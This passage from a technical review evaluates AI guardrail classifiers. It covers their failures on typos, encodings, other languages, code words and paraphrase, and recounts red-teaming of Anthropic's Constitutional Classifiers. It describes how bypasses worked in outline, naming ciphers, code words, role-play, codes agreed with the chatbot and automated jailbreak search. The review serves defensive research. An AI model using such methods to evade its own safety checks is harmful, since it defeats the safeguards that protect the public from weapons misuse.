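The two sets are not directly comparable, however, because the public set includes about 500 harmless conversations, which a permissive model gets right by letting everything through. Nearly all the new prompts were ones that Young wanted blocked. Llama Guard 3 8B's accuracy fell from 51.1 to 24.8 percent, but it blocked only 21.8 percent of harmful prompts overall, so the new ones were no harder for it than the old. Granite Guardian 3.2 5B blocked about half of the harmful prompts in both sets and wrongly blocked a third of the harmless ones.

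Qwen3Guard did perform worse on new prompts. Young's figures imply that it blocked about 90 percent of the harmful public prompts but at most 36 percent of the harmful new ones. The model could have memorized the public prompts, or the new prompts' different style could have caused the drop. Young says that the study can't prove either explanation.

It is also debatable whether some of the new prompts are attacks. One that Young gives as an example asks how an organization would detect and limit a disinformation campaign, and a guardrail may well be right to allow it.

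Newer guardrails score better on public prompts. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, tested 18 guardrail models on prompts sampled from two public collections. Qwen3Guard-8B had an F1 score of 88.4 out of 100, and Llama Guard 3 8B had 73.1. Given Young's result, an operator can't assume this lead will hold for prompts the developers have never seen.

Young also found that two guardrails sometimes answered a prompt instead of judging it. This happened in 13.6 percent of responses from NVIDIA's Nemotron-Safety-8B and 11.1 percent from Granite Guardian 3.2 5B. A program that looks only for the word "unsafe" would treat such an answer as approval. The program should withhold the message unless the guardrail clearly labels it safe.

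### What a hundred prompts can show

Most of these tests used 100 prompts of each kind, so the measured rates could differ considerably from the true rates by chance. The table gives the 95 percent confidence interval for several results, which is the range of true rates reasonably consistent with each result.

| Missed out of 100 | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 to 4% |
| 1 | 0.2 to 5% |
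| 20 | 13 to 29% |
| 32 | 24 to 42% |
| 100 | 96 to 100% |

The sample is large enough to support the main findings about Llama Guard 3 8B. The rise from 1 to 20 percent with typos and the complete failure with Morse code are both far too large to be chance. The sample can't show whether keyword disguises work better against the model than veiled wording, since both had a rate of 32 percent. If two models scored near 50 percent on separate samples of 100 prompts, their scores would have to differ by about 14 points for chance to be an unlikely explanation.

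Smaller differences can be meaningful when both models receive the same prompts. In the homoglyph test, Llama refused 99 harmful requests and Qwen refused 91. A paired comparison found seven cases where only one model refused, and in all seven it was Llama. If each model were equally likely to refuse in such cases, the same model would refuse in all seven only 1.6 percent of the time (2 × 0.5⁷). The difference is therefore probably real, though much smaller than the 69-point gap on harmless requests.

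The figures for Jev are based on even fewer requests, because they count only the 79 that it flagged in plain form. Its rates for leetspeak and Base64 correspond to seven and eight requests, and eight out of 79 is consistent with a true rate of 5 to 19 percent.

These intervals account only for random variation in which prompts were sampled. They apply to real use only if the test prompts are typical of what people will send, and the Joint Research Centre's prompts were unusually blatant. Bassani and Sanchez therefore say that their results have only "negative predictive power", meaning that a model that fails on such prompts has a weakness, but one that passes may still fail on subtler requests.

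## Translation, coded words and rewording by language models

Filters also misread text that nobody has tried to disguise. In 2019 most phones in Myanmar still wrote Burmese in Zawgyi, a font whose encoding is incompatible with Unicode, and Facebook's systems for detecting hate speech had trouble reading ordinary posts. LaGrow and Pruzan (2019), in *Integrating autoconversion*, describe how the company converted all text to Unicode before the check. Spelling rules can't convert a message in another language, a group's code word or a paraphrase into a form the filter will recognize. These already consist of normal characters, so the filter has to assess their meaning.

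### Burmese in two encodings

Zawgyi and Unicode use the same range of code points for Burmese but assign some of them to different signs. The table shows the word "Myanmar" in both encodings, taken from conference slides by Carr, Hoffman and Swartz about Google's Burmese search.

| Encoding | Code points |
|---|---|
| Unicode | 4121, 4156, 4116, 4154, 4121, 4140 |
| Zawgyi | 4155, 4121, 4116, 4153, 4121, 4140 |

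Each version looks right on a phone with the matching font and garbled on a phone with the other font. A pattern filter that lists only the Unicode version misses the Zawgyi one. Adding the Zawgyi version to the list would not be enough, because people can type some vowels before or after the consonant in Zawgyi and the word looks the same on the screen, as if "CTA" also displayed as "CAT".

NFKC can't repair this, because every code point in a Zawgyi text is also a valid Unicode character, and nothing in the text marks which encoding the writer used. Facebook therefore trained a model to estimate the encoding, using public posts whose encoding it already knew. For a new post, the model estimates whether the sequence of code points is more likely in Zawgyi or in Unicode, and a converter then rewrites Zawgyi as Unicode. This is canonicalization, because it reduces two encodings of the same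 text to one before the classifiers run.

Deleting a tag character always restores the word, but a wrong guess about the encoding can turn a readable message into nonsense. Facebook found that its guesses were less accurate for comments and private messages, which are often very short. Its text also didn't all pass through a single point, so engineers had to find every place where people could type Burmese, including user names and video subtitles.

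Once the text was in Unicode, the classifiers still had to recognize hate speech in Burmese. They also had more languages to cover, because Unicode supports minority languages such as Shan and Mon, which Zawgyi doesn't. An assessment that Facebook commissioned concluded that the company had not done enough before 2018 to stop people from using its platform to incite violence in Myanmar.

Saw Aung Myin (2025) wrote in a July petition update that Facebook had switched off automatic conversion for readers. The update does not mention the conversion that runs before the classifiers.

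### How guardrails perform outside English

*Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, 2026) compared five filters in eleven languages, using public test sentences that native speakers had written or checked. The hateful sentences contained no slurs, swear words or open insults, while the harmless ones resembled hate speech, for example by quoting it to object to it. A filter could therefore do well only by working out the purpose of a sentence.

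Kumar, Jain and colleagues (2025) trained one of the filters, PolyGuard, on 17 languages, including all eleven in the test. The table shows AUC-ROC, where 0.50 is no better than guessing. The word list produces no scores, so its row shows balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on hateful and on harmless sentences. The row for native speakers also shows balanced accuracy.

| Filter | English | Spanish | Arabic | Hindi in Latin letters |
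|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word list | 0.43 | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.50 |
| Toxicity classifier | 0.52 | 0.58 | 0.56 | 0.64 |
| Qwen3Guard 0.6B | 0.73 | 0.67 | 0.55 | 0.54 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.59 | 0.54 |
| PolyGuard 7B | 0.87 | 0.82 | 0.59 | 0.54 |
| Individual native speakers | 0.99 | 0.93 | 0.86 | 0.92 |

In nine of the languages, the two larger guardrails averaged 0.81, compared with 0.65 for the small one. In Arabic and Hindi, they were hardly better than guessing. PolyGuard's training data may have included little Hindi in Latin letters, which is how many people type it, but that would not explain its result in Arabic.

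Qwen3Guard 8B missed 77 percent of the hateful Hindi sentences and 9 percent of the English ones. It also wrongly flagged 20 percent of the harmless Hindi sentences and 26 percent of the English ones. Someone who checked only false positives would therefore conclude that the filter worked better in Hindi than in English.

Developers built these guardrails to screen requests to chatbots, not to moderate hate speech, so the scores may understate how well they do their normal task. Two of the three authors work for Tuteliq, which builds its own safety systems.

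In *UbuntuGuard*, Abdullahi, Mgonzo and colleagues (2026) tested guardrails in ten African languages, on a task closer to what guardrails normally do. Doctors, teachers, lawyers and other experts in six African countries wrote questions on sensitive subjects. Language models turned each question into a set of rules for a chatbot and two conversations, one that followed the rules and one that broke them. Google Translate then produced the African-language versions.

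The table shows F1 scores out of 100 for seven of the 15 models. *CultureGuard (2025)* describes the fourth model, which NVIDIA trained partly on culturally adapted translations. The last two can apply rules supplied with each conversation, while the others use fixed rules.

| Model | All in English | African conversation, English rules | All in an African language |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeMoGuard 8B | 37 | 2 | 1 |
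| Llama Guard 3 8B | 50 | 45 | 38 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 64 | 30 | 42 |
| CultureGuard 8B | 87 | 70 | 67 |
| PolyGuard 7B | 58 | 61 | 61 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard 20B | 97 | 85 | 78 |
| DeepSeek 3.1 (a general model) | 98 | 83 | 81 |

PolyGuard may not be an exception, even though its score is slightly higher in the African languages. If half of the conversations break the rules, a filter that flags all of them scores 67, which is higher than PolyGuard's score in any column and equal to CultureGuard's in the last column. Both filters missed more violations in English than in the African languages, so they may have flagged more text in the languages they understood less well.

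When everything was translated, the average error rate across models ranged from 24 percent in Swahili to 44 percent in Nyanja, though the test had only 39 Nyanja conversations. Poor translation may explain part of the gap. The researchers discarded any text that an automatic check scored below 70 percent, including all of the Tumbuka text, but native speakers checked only 20 items in each of four languages.

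Chatbots' own refusals, however, are sometimes weaker in English than in languages with little training data. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026) found that 22 of 61 chatbot configurations were easier to misuse in English.

### Translating first, or training on more languages

An operator with a good English classifier can translate every message into English before checking it. In *Translate, then Detect* (2025), researchers at Meta compared this with running an available classifier on the original text. Translation did better in 13 of 16 languages. For example, AUC-ROC rose from 0.64 to 0.85 in Ukrainian and from 0.57 to 0.67 in Thai.

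The count of 13 overstates how useful translation was. It includes Kannada, Malayalam, Tamil and Telugu, where both methods scored below 0.50, which is worse than guessing. All four come from the same dataset as Hindi, where scores were also below 0.50, so the labels in that dataset may be wrong. The researchers also compared each method's best results, and they tried more combinations of programs for translation. When both methods used the same fixed classifier, translation still scored higher in 12 languages.

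Classifiers trained on similar text in the original language outperformed translation in four of the seven languages that had such classifiers. An operator with labeled examples may therefore do better without translation.

Translation also helped most in languages with plenty of online text, where translation programs are best, so it could widen the gap between languages. *A Survey of Toxicity Detection and Mitigation Strategies for Multilingual Language Models* (2026) warns that meaning drifts most in dialects and mixed-language text, and that a translator can remove an insult or introduce one. A language model may also refuse to translate abuse, in which case the classifier checks the refusal instead of the original message. Meta's researchers largely solved this by training the model further on translation, and the retrained model never refused in the samples that people checked.

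The alternative is to train the guardrail itself on many languages. One such guardrail, PolyGuard, has 1.91 million training examples, about three quarters of which are machine translations of English ones. On its developers' own test in 17 languages, PolyGuard scored an F1 of 87, against 68 for Llama Guard 3 8B. But on XSafety, another public test, it still scored lower in the other languages (35) than in English (72).

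*CultureGuard* describes two kinds of error in translated training data. Translation may change the meaning of an example, or it may turn a harmful example into a harmless one that is still labeled "harmful". CultureGuard's developers kept only examples whose label stayed the same after processing. Kumar and colleagues asked people to label both versions of a sample, and the majority verdicts on the original and the translation nearly always matched (an agreement score of 0.94, where 1 is perfect). Individual people agreed with each other much less (0.46), and better translation can't settle their disagreements about what counts as harmful.

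*CREST* (2025) requires less training because it groups 100 languages by similarity and trains on only 13 well-resourced ones. It relies on the model applying what it learns in one language to similar languages. PolyGuard's training data included both Arabic and Hindi, so even training on a language directly does not guarantee a good result.

### Algospeak

People who share a language can also agree on substitute words. Algospeak, from "algorithm" and "speak", is vocabulary that social media users adopt to avoid automated moderation, real or imagined. *Stronger Together* (2025) gives the examples "unalive" for "kill" or "dead" and "seggs" for "sex". During the COVID-19 pandemic, some users wrote "panini" for "pandemic".

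A canonicalizer could use a sound-based rule to convert "seggs" to "sex", but it can't decode "panini", a correctly spelled word that usually means a sandwich. Adding "panini" to a blocklist would block recipes and café reviews, and people using it as code could switch to another word the same day.

Platforms that ban terms encourage people to invent new ones. *Zeitgeist-Aware Multimodal (ZAM) Datasets of Pro-Eating Disorder Short-Form Videos* (2026) describes this cycle in videos that promote eating disorders, where users also communicate through images and sounds. It reports that the coded language changes rapidly and that harmless material can take on a second meaning after an event in popular culture. The paper does not measure how long terms stay in use, so it gives operators little help in deciding how often to update a list of banned terms.

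Blocking these words can also hurt people who need to discuss the subject. On TikTok, people have used algospeak to support others who self-harm, and "mascara" became a code word in videos about relationships and sexual abuse. A filter that blocked "mascara" would remove survivors' accounts of abuse along with makeup tutorials, and one that blocked "unalive" could hide a request for help. Trained models make similar mistakes. In Sabadin and colleagues' test, the smallest guardrail flagged about two thirds of the sentences that quoted or mentioned hate speech to oppose it.

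Code words have a drawback for the sender too, because some readers won't understand them. Fillies, Robertson and Hancock (2026), in *Algospeak, Hiding in the Open*, measured this with 20 sentences of COVID-19 misinformation. A researcher made 700 versions by altering up to about half the words in each sentence, using seven kinds of change. The study then tested whether seven language models could identify each version as misinformation and, in a separate test, recover the original words.

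An average of 2.7 code words per sentence was enough to get half of the sentences past GPT-4o mini. But with just one unfamiliar code word, the model's rate of correctly recovering the original words fell to 40 percent. With unusual spellings, however, the model could still recover most of the words, and it flagged more than 80 percent of the sentences even at the highest level of change.

The readers in this experiment were language models that had never seen the codes. Fillies and colleagues acknowledge that people who have used a code in their group for months will understand far more, so a sender may lose much less meaning when writing to such a group. The test also required an almost exact match with the original words, which makes a paraphrase look harder to understand than it is.

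### Text reworded by a language model

A good paraphrase, unlike a code word, is clear to readers who haven't been told what it means. A language model can write many paraphrases in seconds, much faster than a person could. The Joint Research Centre's hand-written euphemisms got past most guardrails, and rewording by a model can have a similar effect even when nobody is trying to evade a filter.

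In *Guarding the Meaning*, Pinneri and Louizos (2025) tested this on guardrails that check a chatbot's answers. They used a small language model, Qwen 1.5 4B, to reword answers while keeping the meaning, and then to discard any version it judged to mean something else. The table shows how often at least one remaining version reversed a guardrail's confident verdict.

| Guardrail | Answers first judged unsafe | Answers first judged safe |
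|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 50% | 0.3% |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 75% | 0.8% |
| Granite Guardian 3.1 8B | 60% | 0.1% |
| Granite Guardian 3.1 2B | 36% | 0.8% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 39% | 0.6% |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 53% | 0.5% |

Before the rewording, each guardrail flagged every answer counted in the middle column. After it, Llama Guard 3 8B flagged all versions of only half of them. The figures don't include the share of individual paraphrases that went unflagged, which must be lower because an answer counts as missed if even one of its paraphrases goes unflagged.

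The middle column is also imprecise. Rates of exactly 50, 75 and 60 percent would fit samples as small as two, four and five answers, and the paper does not give the sample sizes. The check on meaning is also weak because the same small model wrote and approved the paraphrases. In a separate test of similar sentences, more than 90 percent of the pairs it accepted matched in meaning, but even a few bad paraphrases can inflate the result, since one per set can produce a false reversal.

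Some reversals clearly had nothing to do with meaning. One guardrail gave the refusal "I am sorry, I cannot answer that" a safety score of 0.98, but gave another refusal, "I cannot engage in unsafe conversations", only 0.41, which counts as unsafe. The word "unsafe" may have lowered the score.

### Paraphrases as training data

Developers can use the same rewording to make a guardrail more consistent. Pinneri and Louizos calculated one target score from the guardrail's scores for all versions of an answer, then trained the guardrail to give every version that score. The method needs no human labels.

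With the plain average as the target, verdicts changed least often, but the guardrails shifted toward labeling everything safe and lost accuracy. Pinneri and Louizos therefore used a target that depends on how the scores are distributed. For example, if most versions score low and a few score much higher, the target stays near the low scores, so the few high scores can't make the whole set look safe.

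The table shows results for the three larger guardrails. "Reversals" is the average rate for answers first judged unsafe, uncertain and safe. Accuracy comes from a separate public test.

| Guardrail | Reversals before | Reversals after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 45% | 25% | 72% | 75% |
| Granite Guardian 3.1 8B | 28% | 9% | 81% | 83% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 30% | 16% | 48% | 49% |

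ShieldGemma changed its verdicts about half as often after the training but was still wrong on half of the accuracy test. The training uses only the guardrail's own scores, so if those scores are wrong for every version of an answer, the training makes them more consistent but doesn't correct them.

The improvement also carried over only partly to styles absent from the training data, such as legal language and pirate talk. For these styles, Llama Guard reversed fewer of its "unsafe" verdicts (37 percent, down from 58) but more of its "safe" ones (10 percent, up from 6). Granite Guardian's reversals of "safe" verdicts rose from 19 to 27 percent. Harmless answers in an unusual style were therefore more likely than before to be wrongly flagged as unsafe.

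### Classifiers that still depend on single words

Guardrails may react to wording because it helps predict the labels in their training data. *Shortcut Learning in Safety* (Tasawong, Laosaengpha and colleagues, 2025) examined WildGuard's training data, much of which was written by a language model. The safe examples were typically questions and the harmful ones commands, so a classifier could score well on such data by looking for "How", "What" or a question mark.

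To find these telltale words, the researchers calculated a score for each word w and label y, where p stands for the share of training examples:

score(w, y) = p(w, y) × log(p(y given w) ÷ p(y))

Suppose half of all examples are safe, "how" appears in 10 percent of all examples, and 90 percent of the examples with "how" are safe. The score of "how" for the label "safe" is then 0.09 × log(0.9 ÷ 0.5), or about 0.053. A word that appears in one example in a thousand, always a safe one, scores only 0.0007. The highest scores therefore go to words that are common and appear mostly with one label, which are the words a classifier gains most from learning.

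WildGuard and NVIDIA's NemoGuard did rely on such words. When the researchers gave them meaningless lists of words typical of harmful examples, both raised more false alarms than they did for random words. Words typical of safe examples had the opposite effect, increasing the number of harmful prompts that NemoGuard missed from about 40 to 135 out of 683.

The researchers then tried to remove this influence without retraining WildGuard. They shuffled the words of each prompt, which destroys the sentence but keeps the telltale words, and ran the classifier again. The shuffled text's score had to come mostly from single words, so they subtracted part of it from the original score. The table shows averages over six public tests at the strongest setting.

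| Correction | Harmful prompts missed | Share of flagged prompts that were harmless |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.4% | 30.8% |
| For words typical of harmful examples | 13.7% | 25.0% |
| For words typical of safe examples | 5.0% | 34.9% |

Each correction reduced one kind of error and increased the other. The telltale words had also helped WildGuard classify many prompts correctly, and subtracting their influence did not make it any better at interpreting the sentence. The method also runs the classifier twice for every prompt. Tasawong and colleagues conclude that developers need to address the problem during training, with more varied examples.

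*The Illusion of Intent* reports that probes, simple classifiers that read a language model's activations, depend even more on telltale words. Their AUC-ROC fell from 1.0 to below 0.10 when the researchers removed those words. That is far worse than guessing, so the probes must usually have ranked harmless prompts as more dangerous than harmful ones.

The paper proposes training on pairs of prompts that use the same vocabulary but differ in intent. Paraphrases alone can't provide this contrast, because every version of a text has the same label. In a small pilot study, probes trained on such pairs were substantially better than ordinary probes at telling apart prompts with the same vocabulary.

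## Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers under red-teaming

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are guardrail models that stop its Claude chatbots from helping people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. They are named after a "constitution", a written list of allowed and forbidden content from which a language model generates their training examples. Anthropic included translations, paraphrases and disguised text in this training data from the start.

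Anthropic has published results from several rounds of red-teaming, in which people attack a system to find its weaknesses. Participants spent more than 8,000 hours on the three best-documented rounds. Each round tested a different version of the classifiers, so a result for one version may not hold for another.

### From written rules to training examples

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes the first generation of the classifiers. For chemical weapons, the forbidden list includes acquiring and purifying restricted chemicals, and the allowed list includes explaining high-school chemistry. Anthropic's web post about the same work, also titled *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), gives the shorter example that recipes for mustard are allowed but recipes for mustard gas are not.

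The developers turn the lists into training data in four steps:

1. A language model without safety training writes questions in every category, then harmful and harmless answers to them. Another model removes any refusals it wrote by accident.
2. The developers alter the examples without changing their meaning. They translate them, reword them, apply known methods of attack, and combine these changes.
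3. A language model receives descriptions of known attacks and writes new ones.
4. The developers add ordinary questions and answers, so that the classifiers learn what harmless text looks like.

This training teaches the classifier to recognize disguised text directly, whereas a canonicalizer first converts the text to a standard form. Detection improved as the developers used more data, more kinds of alteration and larger classifiers. They can also cover a new subject by rewriting the lists and generating new examples.

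The classifiers are deliberately narrow. The chemical-weapons classifier's allowed list includes making fake IDs and computer viruses, because it is meant to detect only chemical weapons. Claude's own training has to handle other harmful requests.

### Separate checks on the question and the answer

The first generation has two classifiers, both fine-tuned language models. The input classifier checks the user's message. It is trained to block forbidden questions, attempts to agree on a code with the chatbot, and requests for an answer that nobody could understand without the question. Attackers in the SaTML contest got past output filters by inventing such codes with the chatbot.

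The output classifier is a streaming classifier. After each token, it estimates the probability that the complete answer will be harmful, and the service stops the answer if the estimate exceeds a threshold.

A stop is final, so what matters in use is the highest estimate so far. Training on that figure alone can be unstable, because the classifier then learns from only one token in each answer. Sharma and colleagues therefore began with the estimate at the current token and gradually switched:

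training estimate = (1 − ω) × current estimate + ω × highest estimate so far

The weight ω rises from 0 to 1 over the first three quarters of training. If the estimates for three tokens are 0.2, 0.9 and 0.3, the training estimate at the third token is 0.3 at the start, 0.6 when ω is 0.5, and 0.9 at the end.

### A prototype that refused 44 percent of traffic

Anthropic first tested a prototype through HackerOne, a company that runs programs paying people to report security flaws. It invited 405 of 800 applicants, and 183 actively took part over two months. They tried to get answers to ten forbidden questions about weapons, for up to $15,000 per report. Sharma and colleagues estimate the total effort at 4,720 hours, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 3,242 to 7,417.

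Red-teamers tried to find a universal bypass, a single method that works for the vast majority of questions in a subject. A language model judged each answer by comparing it with answers from a model without safeguards. An answer passed if it scored at least half as many points for detail as those answers did.

None of the 113 reports succeeded on all ten questions, though nine succeeded on more than six. When the researchers required full detail, no report succeeded on more than five, and the best participant succeeded on six across all their reports.

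One reported attack had seemed to succeed completely, but only because a software error sent users up to 128 more tokens after the output classifier had flagged an answer.

The prototype also refused about 44 percent of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, so the test does not show that a usable system would resist the same attacks. In most of the best reports, red-teamers either reworded the questions until they looked innocent or got the model to write very long answers, which earned points through their length. Sharma and colleagues think many of these answers were less useful than their scores suggest.

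They also ran a tenth of the participants' prompts through systems with different safeguards:

| System | Prompts that got a harmful answer |
|---|---|
| No safety training | 16% |
| Ordinary safety training | 14% |
| Safety training and input classifier | 2% |
| Safety training and both classifiers | 0.5% |

Even the model without safety training gave a harmful answer to only 16 percent, probably because participants had changed the questions so much that the answers no longer contained the forbidden information. The input classifier made the largest difference.

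### Why Anthropic counts universal bypasses

Anthropic's reasoning is that making a weapon takes many steps, and a person without training would need reliable help with most of them. Sharma and colleagues illustrate this with a simple model. Suppose the work has 50 steps, and someone with an unguarded chatbot completes each with a probability of 95 percent. The guarded chatbot gives a detailed answer 60 percent of the time. Otherwise it gives a partial answer, which leads to success half the time. The probability of completing a step is then:

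0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.77

Completing all 50 steps becomes about 36,000 times less likely, because (0.95 ÷ 0.77)⁵⁰ ≈ 36,000. The paper's simulation gives a median reduction of about 100,000-fold. Both figures are based on one independent try per step, but Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that people could recover from some mistakes by asking again.

When Anthropic announced the results, the software developer Simon Willison objected to the goal, arguing that a method that works on only some of the questions would still reveal worrying gaps. The simple model supports his argument for shorter tasks, because with three steps the same safeguards reduce the chance of success by only about half.

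### A version cheap enough to use

Sharma and colleagues then built a version on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a smaller model, and limited it to chemical weapons. They expanded the allowed list and adjusted the thresholds to reduce false alarms.

Anthropic tested this version with automatically generated attacks instead of human red-teamers. Of 10,000 attack prompts, 86 percent succeeded against Claude without the classifiers and 4.4 percent with them. The test data included 5,681 attempts that used methods absent from the training data. That makes the test harder than Baszta's, but nobody adapted the attacks to the classifiers' responses.

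The streaming check usually stopped answers before they revealed harmful information. When the researchers cut off the blocked answers where the output classifier would have stopped them, 117 (about 1.2 percent of all attempts) already contained harmful information.

In a sample of 5,000 conversations, the classifiers raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or 19 conversations. The increase was not statistically significant, but it was more noticeable for questions about chemistry, so it probably affects chemists and students more than the average user. The classifiers increased the computing needed to run the chatbot by 23.7 percent.

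### The public challenge of February 2025

From February 3 to 10, 2025, Anthropic let anyone attack a guarded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The challenge had eight questions about chemical weapons, and participants had to pass each one to reach the next. Anthropic counted 339 participants, more than 300,000 chats and about 3,700 hours of work. The 339 includes only people who passed the first question.

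Nobody passed all eight levels in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two. Anthropic judged that one of them had found a universal bypass and another had come close, and paid the four a total of $55,000. The successful methods included ciphers, code words and role-play, so disguised text could still get past the classifiers even though they had been trained on it.

Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) estimates that the four needed an average of 50 hours each, and at least 33. A bypass that worked on seven questions did not automatically work on the eighth, which took at least three more hours. The answers that passed were also less complete than an unguarded model's, averaging 4.8 points for detail against 7.0, partly because participants moved on as soon as they passed.

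Participants had two advantages over a real attacker. They learned from an automatic grader whether an answer was detailed enough, while a real attacker might have to try the instructions to find out. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, so participants could keep refining a method that partly worked.

The deployed classifiers could still be easier to beat than those in the challenge. When Anthropic introduced them in May 2025, it warned that they were smaller and aimed for fewer false alarms. It therefore added other protections. Slower classifiers look for attacks in past conversations, and staff can often adjust the main classifiers within one to ten days of discovering a bypass. Some users can work without the classifiers after Anthropic has vetted them.

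### What government testers found

Two government bodies, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), tested several versions of the classifiers before and after release. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that the testers found universal bypasses, some of which used disguised text. Anthropic patched some weaknesses, but one discovery led it to redesign the system.

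These testers had far more information than the participants in the public challenge. Anthropic gave them unprotected models, documents about the design, and the classifiers' scores for each attempt. With the scores, they could tell whether a change to an attack had helped even when the classifier still blocked it. Few real attackers would have this access, but the results show how much weaker the system was against an adaptive attacker who knew the defense well.

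### Judging the answer together with the question

The redesigned system appeared in January 2026. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) trace the first generation's main weaknesses to its separate checks of questions and answers. A forbidden question can look harmless if its parts are spread through a long text, and the answer can look harmless if it uses code words.

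Suppose a message defines "banana" as a code word for something forbidden. An output classifier that receives only the answer may classify it as ordinary advice about storing bananas. If it also receives the message, it can use the definition to identify the real subject.

Cunningham and colleagues therefore replaced the two classifiers with an exchange classifier, which checks the question first and then keeps checking the answer, in the context of the question, as the model writes it. They found that the existing input classifier could do this without special training. It used 50 percent more compute than the old pair because a larger model now had to check the answers as well.

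Disguises also make the chatbot less capable. On a test of difficult science questions, Claude Opus 4 answered 74 percent correctly in plain text, but only 49 and 32 percent under two attacks that disguised the text. The gap between the two attacks worried the researchers because it suggests that attackers could find one that reduces accuracy even less.

### A cheap check before an expensive one

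To reduce computation, Cunningham and colleagues added a small classifier that checks every exchange and passes only suspicious ones to a larger classifier. Many false alarms are acceptable from the small classifier because it doesn't block anything itself, as with the word list that O'Brien and colleagues used on training documents.

The small classifier costs about a third as much to run as the larger one and passes on about 10 percent of traffic. If the larger classifier costs 1 unit for each exchange, the average cost of the two-stage system is:

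1/3 + 0.10 × 1 ≈ 0.43

This is less than half the cost of running the larger classifier on everything. More efficient models and software reduced the cost further.

The final version replaces the small classifier with a probe, which uses the activations that Claude already computes while writing an answer. For a typical open model, a probe takes about 377,000 operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a separate small language model. The probe sends about 5.5 percent of traffic to the second classifier. The system then combines the two scores, weighting the probe's at 55 percent and the classifier's at 45 percent.

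The probe's training labels apply only to whole exchanges. If two answers begin with the same harmless overview and only one becomes harmful, ordinary training would push the probe's estimate for the shared beginning toward 50 percent. Cunningham and colleagues instead gave each position in an answer a weight based on its score z, averaged over 16 tokens:

weight of a position = exp(z) ÷ sum of exp(z) over all positions

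If an answer had only two positions, with scores of −4 and 2, the first would get 0.2 percent of the weight and the second 99.8 percent. The probe can therefore score the overview as harmless and learn mainly from the part that looks harmful. If it confidently flags part of a harmless answer, that mistake also gets a large weight, so the probe learns to avoid false alarms.

On about 7,000 exchanges from earlier red-teaming, the probe performed almost as well as the larger classifier. The two together did better than either alone because they made different mistakes. The probe also flagged harmless scientific requests more often, which fits the finding in *The Illusion of Intent* that probes can depend heavily on telltale words.

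### Comparing the four systems

Cunningham and colleagues ran similar bounty programs on the first-generation design and the three newer ones. They counted "high-risk" bypasses, which got answers at least half as detailed as an unguarded model's on more than five of eight questions.

| System | Computing cost, first generation = 100 | High-risk bypasses | Attempts | Production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
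| Separate classifiers (first generation) | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two classifiers in stages | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

The new system clearly uses much less computing than the earlier one. In a post about it, Anthropic says the final version adds about 1 percent to the computing needed to run Claude Opus 4.

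The evidence that the later generation is also harder to bypass is much weaker. At the first generation's rate, 198,000 attempts would have produced 3.7 high-risk bypasses on average, but they would still have produced one or none by chance about 12 percent of the time. The tests also differed in the model behind the classifiers and in some of the questions and rewards.

The post also describes the refusal rate of 0.05 percent as an 87 percent drop from the original system, based on the 0.38 percent from the 2025 sample. The drop is only about a third when measured against the 0.073 percent that the first-generation design refused in production. The two intermediate systems refused less than the final one, though the final one still refused only one request in 2,000. Some of the refused requests may have been harmful, so this is not strictly a false positive rate.

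Participants found four universal bypasses of the first-generation design and one of the exchange classifier, which took 100 hours to find. They found none for either of the two-stage systems, although they spent an estimated 1,736 hours attacking the final version. But Cunningham and colleagues report in a footnote that experts outside the bounty program found universal bypasses of the version with two classifiers, using automated tools and substantial effort. A bounty that ends without a universal bypass is therefore weak evidence that none exists.

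### Automated attacks in 2026

In February 2026, UK AISI's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* reported the first fully automated method to produce universal bypasses of Constitutional Classifiers. The method also worked against OpenAI's input classifier for GPT-5. Anthropic and OpenAI developed countermeasures before publication. UK AISI doubts that better classifiers alone can stop such methods and recommends looking for suspicious patterns across many requests. An automated search needs many attempts, so a service that counts blocked requests can detect the search even if it misses the final, successful request.

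Anthropic has since automated its own red-teaming. In an October 2026 update to its safety roadmap, it compared an automated system with human participants in bounties on its biological-weapons classifiers between April and September. Across 24 combinations of eight questions and three generations of production classifiers, the automated system beat the best human submission in 23 and tied in one. It took 24 to 48 hours, while the bounties ran for weeks or months.

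Anthropic did not publish the scores, so the comparison doesn't show how much forbidden information either side obtained. But the comparison makes the 2025 estimates in human hours a poor guide to how much effort an attack takes now. Defenders also benefit, because they can test each new classifier within two days.

Most of the evidence on Constitutional Classifiers still comes from Anthropic, which designed the bounties, wrote the questions and graded the answers. Independent testing has been less reassuring. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about UK AISI's work, Xander Davies (2025) reported that his team had broken every system it tested. Bypasses for biological misuse took about five hours, compared with ten minutes for other harmful content. Developers have concentrated their strongest safeguards on a few subjects, and the difference suggests that this makes attacks there harder but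 not impossible.

### A narrow bypass with wide consequences

Anthropic has also applied classifiers to cybersecurity. For Claude Fable 5, it defined four categories of use and set a wider safety margin than for its other models. Allowed and forbidden content are harder to separate in cybersecurity than in chemical weapons, because the same information about a software flaw can help someone repair or exploit it. A wider margin presumably blocks more legitimate security work.

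In June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and the related model Mythos 5 after somebody found a bypass. Willison (2026) noted that Anthropic still reported no universal bypass of Mythos and called this one "a potential narrow, non-universal jailbreak". If that description was right, a bypass that would not have counted as universal in Anthropic's contests still led to the suspension of two models.

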